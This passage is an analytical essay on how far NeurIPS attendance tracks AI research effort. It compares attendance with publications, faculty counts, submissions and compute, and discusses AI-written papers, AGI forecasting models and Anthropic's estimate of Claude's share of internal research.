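When the fact sheet appears, attendance in Sydney, Atlanta, Paris and online is best recorded separately. Comparing Sydney alone with San Diego would leave out people who chose a nearer site. Comparing the combined total with 2025 would be better, but it would still mix growth in demand with the effect of shorter journeys and extra places. The first comparison to avoid this problem will be with another NeurIPS held at a similar set of sites.

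## Judging research effort from attendance

Even with a fixed basket and no series breaks, attendance counts the people at a conference, not the people doing research. A simple formula links the two:

attendance = researchers × participation rate ÷ research share

The participation rate is the share of AI researchers who attend, and the research share is the share of attendees who do AI research. If 10,000 researchers attend and make up 80% of attendees, total attendance is 12,500. Attendance grows as fast as the number of AI researchers only if both shares stay constant or change by the same proportion.

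The invented figures below show how far the growth rates can diverge:

| Case | Researchers | Participation rate | Research share | Attendance | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting year | 100,000 | 5% | 100% | 5,000 | |
| Later year, researchers attend more often | 150,000 | 8% | 100% | 12,000 | 140% |
| Later year, other people come as well | 150,000 | 8% | 80% | 15,000 | 200% |
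| Later year, the changes cancel out | 150,000 | 4% | 80% | 7,500 | 50% |

The number of researchers grows by 50% in every case. A forecaster who saw only the 140% would overstate the field's growth almost threefold.

The real participation rate is probably low. Stanford HAI publishes a count of AI authors and inventors by the data provider Zeki, which looks for people who have produced papers, datasets or models. The figures for 21 countries in 2025 add up to about 523,000 people, 220,520 of them in the United States. Registrations for NeurIPS 2025 equal 5% of that total. The participation rate under Zeki's definition must be lower than 5%, because the count leaves out China and some registrants don't do research.

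Because NeurIPS registrations equal only about 5% of the 523,000 AI authors and inventors, a small change in how many of them choose to attend has a large effect on attendance. If one more percentage point registered, NeurIPS would gain about 5,200 registrations, a rise of 20%, without any new researchers. The 5% is only a rough guide, because Zeki counts fewer AI authors and inventors in Japan than in Singapore, which is hard to believe. Stanford HAI gives the country totals for 2025 alone, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

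### Who attends

In *What Size Should NeurIPS Be?* (2019), the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan argued that the mix of people at NeurIPS was changing. The conference was growing much faster than any of the PhD programmes that could supply attendees, and Irpan guessed that it was also outgrowing the number of undergraduates and master's students. Irpan reasoned that the newcomers therefore had to come from industry and the wider data science community, so a random attendee was increasingly likely to be an enthusiast or someone with a machine learning job at a big company.

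In terms of the formula, Irpan's argument suggests that the research share was falling, but the growth rates alone don't show this. If one in five PhD students attended in one year and two in five a few years later, student attendance would double with no new students. This is plausible, since Irpan says that people who can afford one conference a year pick NeurIPS because everyone else will be there, which makes the conference more attractive as it grows. Many people in industry also do research, and a newcomer from a company laboratory adds as much to research effort as one from a university.

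There is little direct evidence on attendees from that period. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) reports a survey of close to 100 people at the conference, of whom 77% had come to learn about AI trends, 15% to network and 8% to look for jobs. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on the 77% would be about eight percentage points. The answers also don't show which attendees do research, since a doctoral student and a bank's data scientist might both come to learn about trends.

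Synced's sponsorship figures fit Irpan's account better. Sponsorship rose from $840,000 in 2016 to $1.76 million in 2017. Around 28% of the corporate sponsors were financial firms, which mostly came to recruit and keep up with the field. These figures show commercial interest, but not how many of the 8,000 attendees came from companies.

Author counts give a partial answer for more recent years. Chen and colleagues counted 3,836 different first authors at NeurIPS 2024. If all of them had travelled to Vancouver, they would have made up 23% of in-person registrations. Co-authors, workshop speakers, students, recruiters and engineers made up the rest, in unknown proportions. The lottery for non-authors may well have raised the research share that year.

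Some newcomers are researchers from other subjects. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology joining the field. A physicist who switches to machine learning adds to AI research effort, but one who keeps working on physics and starts going to NeurIPS raises attendance while adding little to AI research.

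### Company researchers

If leading AI companies have become more secretive and send fewer of their researchers to conferences, the share of researchers who attend would fall, and attendance would understate the growth of research.

Companies may be publishing less of the most influential work. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Over the same period, companies continued to dominate the building of AI systems. They made 87 of the 95 notable models that the research organisation Epoch AI identified in 2025, and 80 of the 95 were released without their training code.

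The fall from 19 to six probably overstates the change. Google appears on seven of the top 100 papers for 2024, but only six count as industry papers, so at least one of Google's must be in another category, such as collaborations with universities. More joint work could explain part of the drop. Recent papers are also still accumulating citations, so the list may change.

A company can publish less of its research and still send staff to conferences to recruit and to hear about other people's work. The NeurIPS fact sheet for 2025 doesn't break registrations down by employer, so the effect of secrecy on attendance is unknown.

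### Other measures of research effort

Attendance has grown much faster than some other measures of AI research and more slowly than others:

| Measure | Period | Change | Annual growth rate | NeurIPS attendance, same period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | 9% | 23% |
| AI faculty | 2015–2024 | nearly doubled | just under 8% | 20% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 9,467 to 21,575 | 18% | 3%, from an online year |

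The publication figures come from Stanford HAI, the faculty figures from Chen and colleagues and the submission figures from NeurIPS.

From 2013 to 2024, NeurIPS attendance grew 9.9-fold and publications 2.5-fold. If the number of researchers grew in line with publications, attendance per researcher rose 3.9-fold. A rise of about that size would result if researchers became twice as likely to attend and the share of attendees who are researchers halved. These changes are large but not impossible for a conference that went from 2,000 people to 20,000.

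Alternatively, publications may be the poorer measure, because counts of papers depend heavily on what is included. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) cites an earlier AI Index total of almost 500,000 publications for 2021, nearly twice the current edition's figure for 2024. It also cites a count by Krenn and colleagues in which the monthly number of AI papers doubles roughly every 23 months, which is growth of 44% a year. That count had passed 4,000 papers a month in 2023. At an annual rate, this is about a fifth of the Index's total for that year, so the count must cover a much narrower set of papers.

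The number of papers can also grow faster than the number of researchers. Chen and colleagues found that papers per academic doubled, which means that publications in their data grew much faster than the number of professors. Their faculty count divides each professor among the areas they work in, so a professor active in AI and one other area counts as half an AI professor. This avoids double counting, but the count leaves out students and company researchers. If professors now supervise more students, some of the rise in papers per professor reflects more people doing research, and growth in faculty understates growth in research effort.

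Submissions to NeurIPS have an advantage over attendance as a measure of research effort because a full venue or a move online doesn't directly limit them. But they include repeats, since authors can revise a rejected paper and resubmit it the next year. NeurIPS rejected about three quarters of its 2025 submissions. The number of submissions also depends on how many papers each person writes and how many authors choose NeurIPS over another conference.

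The review pool is closer to a count of people. NeurIPS lists 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 240 senior area chairs for 2025, a total of 24,146. But the organisers recruit reviewers to match the number of papers, and in 2025 they had to bring in more first-time area chairs. So the pool can grow because NeurIPS recruits a larger share of existing researchers.

### Papers written with AI

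Paper counts are becoming harder to interpret because researchers now use AI to write papers. In 2026, the NeurIPS position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view, required people to write most of the text themselves. The organisers checked the submissions with Pangram, which detects AI-generated text, and NeurIPS (2026) published the results in June.

Pangram divides a paper into passages of roughly 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. In 2026, 28.2% of submissions to the position paper track scored 100%, up from 8.2% in 2025. The organisers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review and asked for evidence of human work on another 123. In the datasets and evaluations track, the share of sampled papers scoring at least 50% also rose, from 5.6% to 43.7%.

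A score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word. When the organisers used shorter passages of about 100 words, only around 2% of the position papers scored 100%, although AI text is also easier to miss in shorter passages. But none of the 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT came out, scored even 50%, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increase.

A paper with AI-written text can still report research done by people. But if AI reduces the time spent writing, the same researcher can submit more papers, and submissions will grow faster than the number of researchers. Attendance is less affected because a person with five papers still counts as one attendee.

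Attendance figures are easy to collect, cover many years and come out early. ICML published its 2026 registrations on the opening day, while the publication counts in the Index's 2026 edition stop at 2024. Attendance also includes company researchers who never publish. Over the past decade, it has changed in the same direction as publications, submissions and faculty numbers, though at different rates.

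### Why the growth rate matters to forecasters

One use of researcher numbers is to calculate research productivity, the amount of progress per researcher. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors popularized this measure in an article arguing that ideas are getting harder to find. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) recounts their estimate that sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Across the economy, they found that research productivity halves every 13 years.

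The same calculation for AI depends on the growth rate chosen for researchers. If progress is steady and researchers increase by a fraction g each year, productivity changes by

1 / (1 + g) − 1

If research effort grows by 23% a year, as NeurIPS attendance did, research productivity falls by 19% a year and halves in a little over three years. If effort grows by 9%, as publications did, productivity falls by 8% a year and halves in about eight years. Someone who used attendance would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find about four times as fast in AI as in the economy at large, but much of that difference could come from a larger share of researchers going to NeurIPS.

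Economists also disagree about the underlying claim. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes objections that ideas are becoming easier to produce and that the measurements are flawed. It also finds at least five measures of research productivity, which don't rise and fall together. Steady progress is a strong assumption for AI in particular.

Forecasting models use researcher numbers more directly. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, by 2036. Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers his estimate of that chance as trials fail. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, so faster growth in researchers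 means more trials each year.

Davidson wanted to know how fast the number of AI researchers was growing but found no source that reported it. Headcounts, conference attendance and paper counts suggested rates from 3% to 21%. The top of the range matches AI Impacts' figure for large conferences and may well come from it. Davidson preferred to use the number of papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

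For a starting assumption of a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year of research, a short formula reproduces the results in Davidson's table:

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16k / (300 + 64k + 16k)

Here 64 is the number of years without success from 1956 to 2020, and 16 is the number of years from 2020 to 2036. The factor k compares the growth of AI research with 4.3% a year, the average growth in US researchers since 1930:

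k = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.043)

If AI research grows at 4.3%, k is 1 and the chance is 4.2%. At 11% growth the chance is 7.9%, and at 21% it is 11%. The growth rates for 2013–2024 would instead give a chance of about 7% based on publications and about 11% based on NeurIPS attendance. The chances differ less than the growth rates do because faster growth also means that more trials had already failed by 2020.

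These probabilities don't account for progress since 2021, so they are useful now only for showing how sensitive the model is to its assumptions. The choice of input mattered more than the choice of growth rate. Davidson's central estimate was 8% when trials depended on researcher-years and 15% when they depended on the computing power used to train AI, partly because the compute version could reasonably count trials from a later date.

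Other models are more sensitive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technology as a whole, with steady growth in productivity proportional to growth in the number of researchers. By default, the number of researchers grows by 4% and productivity by 1.25%, so ten times faster progress would need 40% growth in researchers. In such a model, using 23% instead of 9% would make predicted progress about two and a half times as fast.

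### Compute and research done by AI

Even a perfect count of researchers would omit computing power, which is a large part of what now goes into AI research. Stanford HAI reports that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is a 36-fold increase over three years, while NeurIPS attendance grew by 71%. Researchers with more computing power can run more and larger experiments without any increase in conference attendance.

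AI systems also do a growing share of the research. The AI company Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

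The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. The obvious weakness is that Claude was judging its own contribution. The figure also covers only one company, which builds AI, and could be very different for a typical university group.

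Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of each researcher. The estimate draws on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Output rose by less than that because coding is only part of research. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

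If the estimate is right, the effect on research effort is larger than that of several years of staff growth. A laboratory that grows from 100 researchers to 110 while doubling each one's output does 120% more work, but it sends only 10% more people to NeurIPS if the same share of its researchers attend. Attendance could even fall while research effort rises, if companies need fewer researchers.

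AI's contribution also changes the meaning of research productivity. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If the rate of progress doubled in a year while the number of researchers grew by 23%, progress per researcher would rise by 63%. With 9% growth, it would rise by 83%. Either result would reverse the decline calculated above, but neither would show that ideas had become easier for people to find, because the calculation credits researchers with work done by AI.

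Outsiders can't check the doubling in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.
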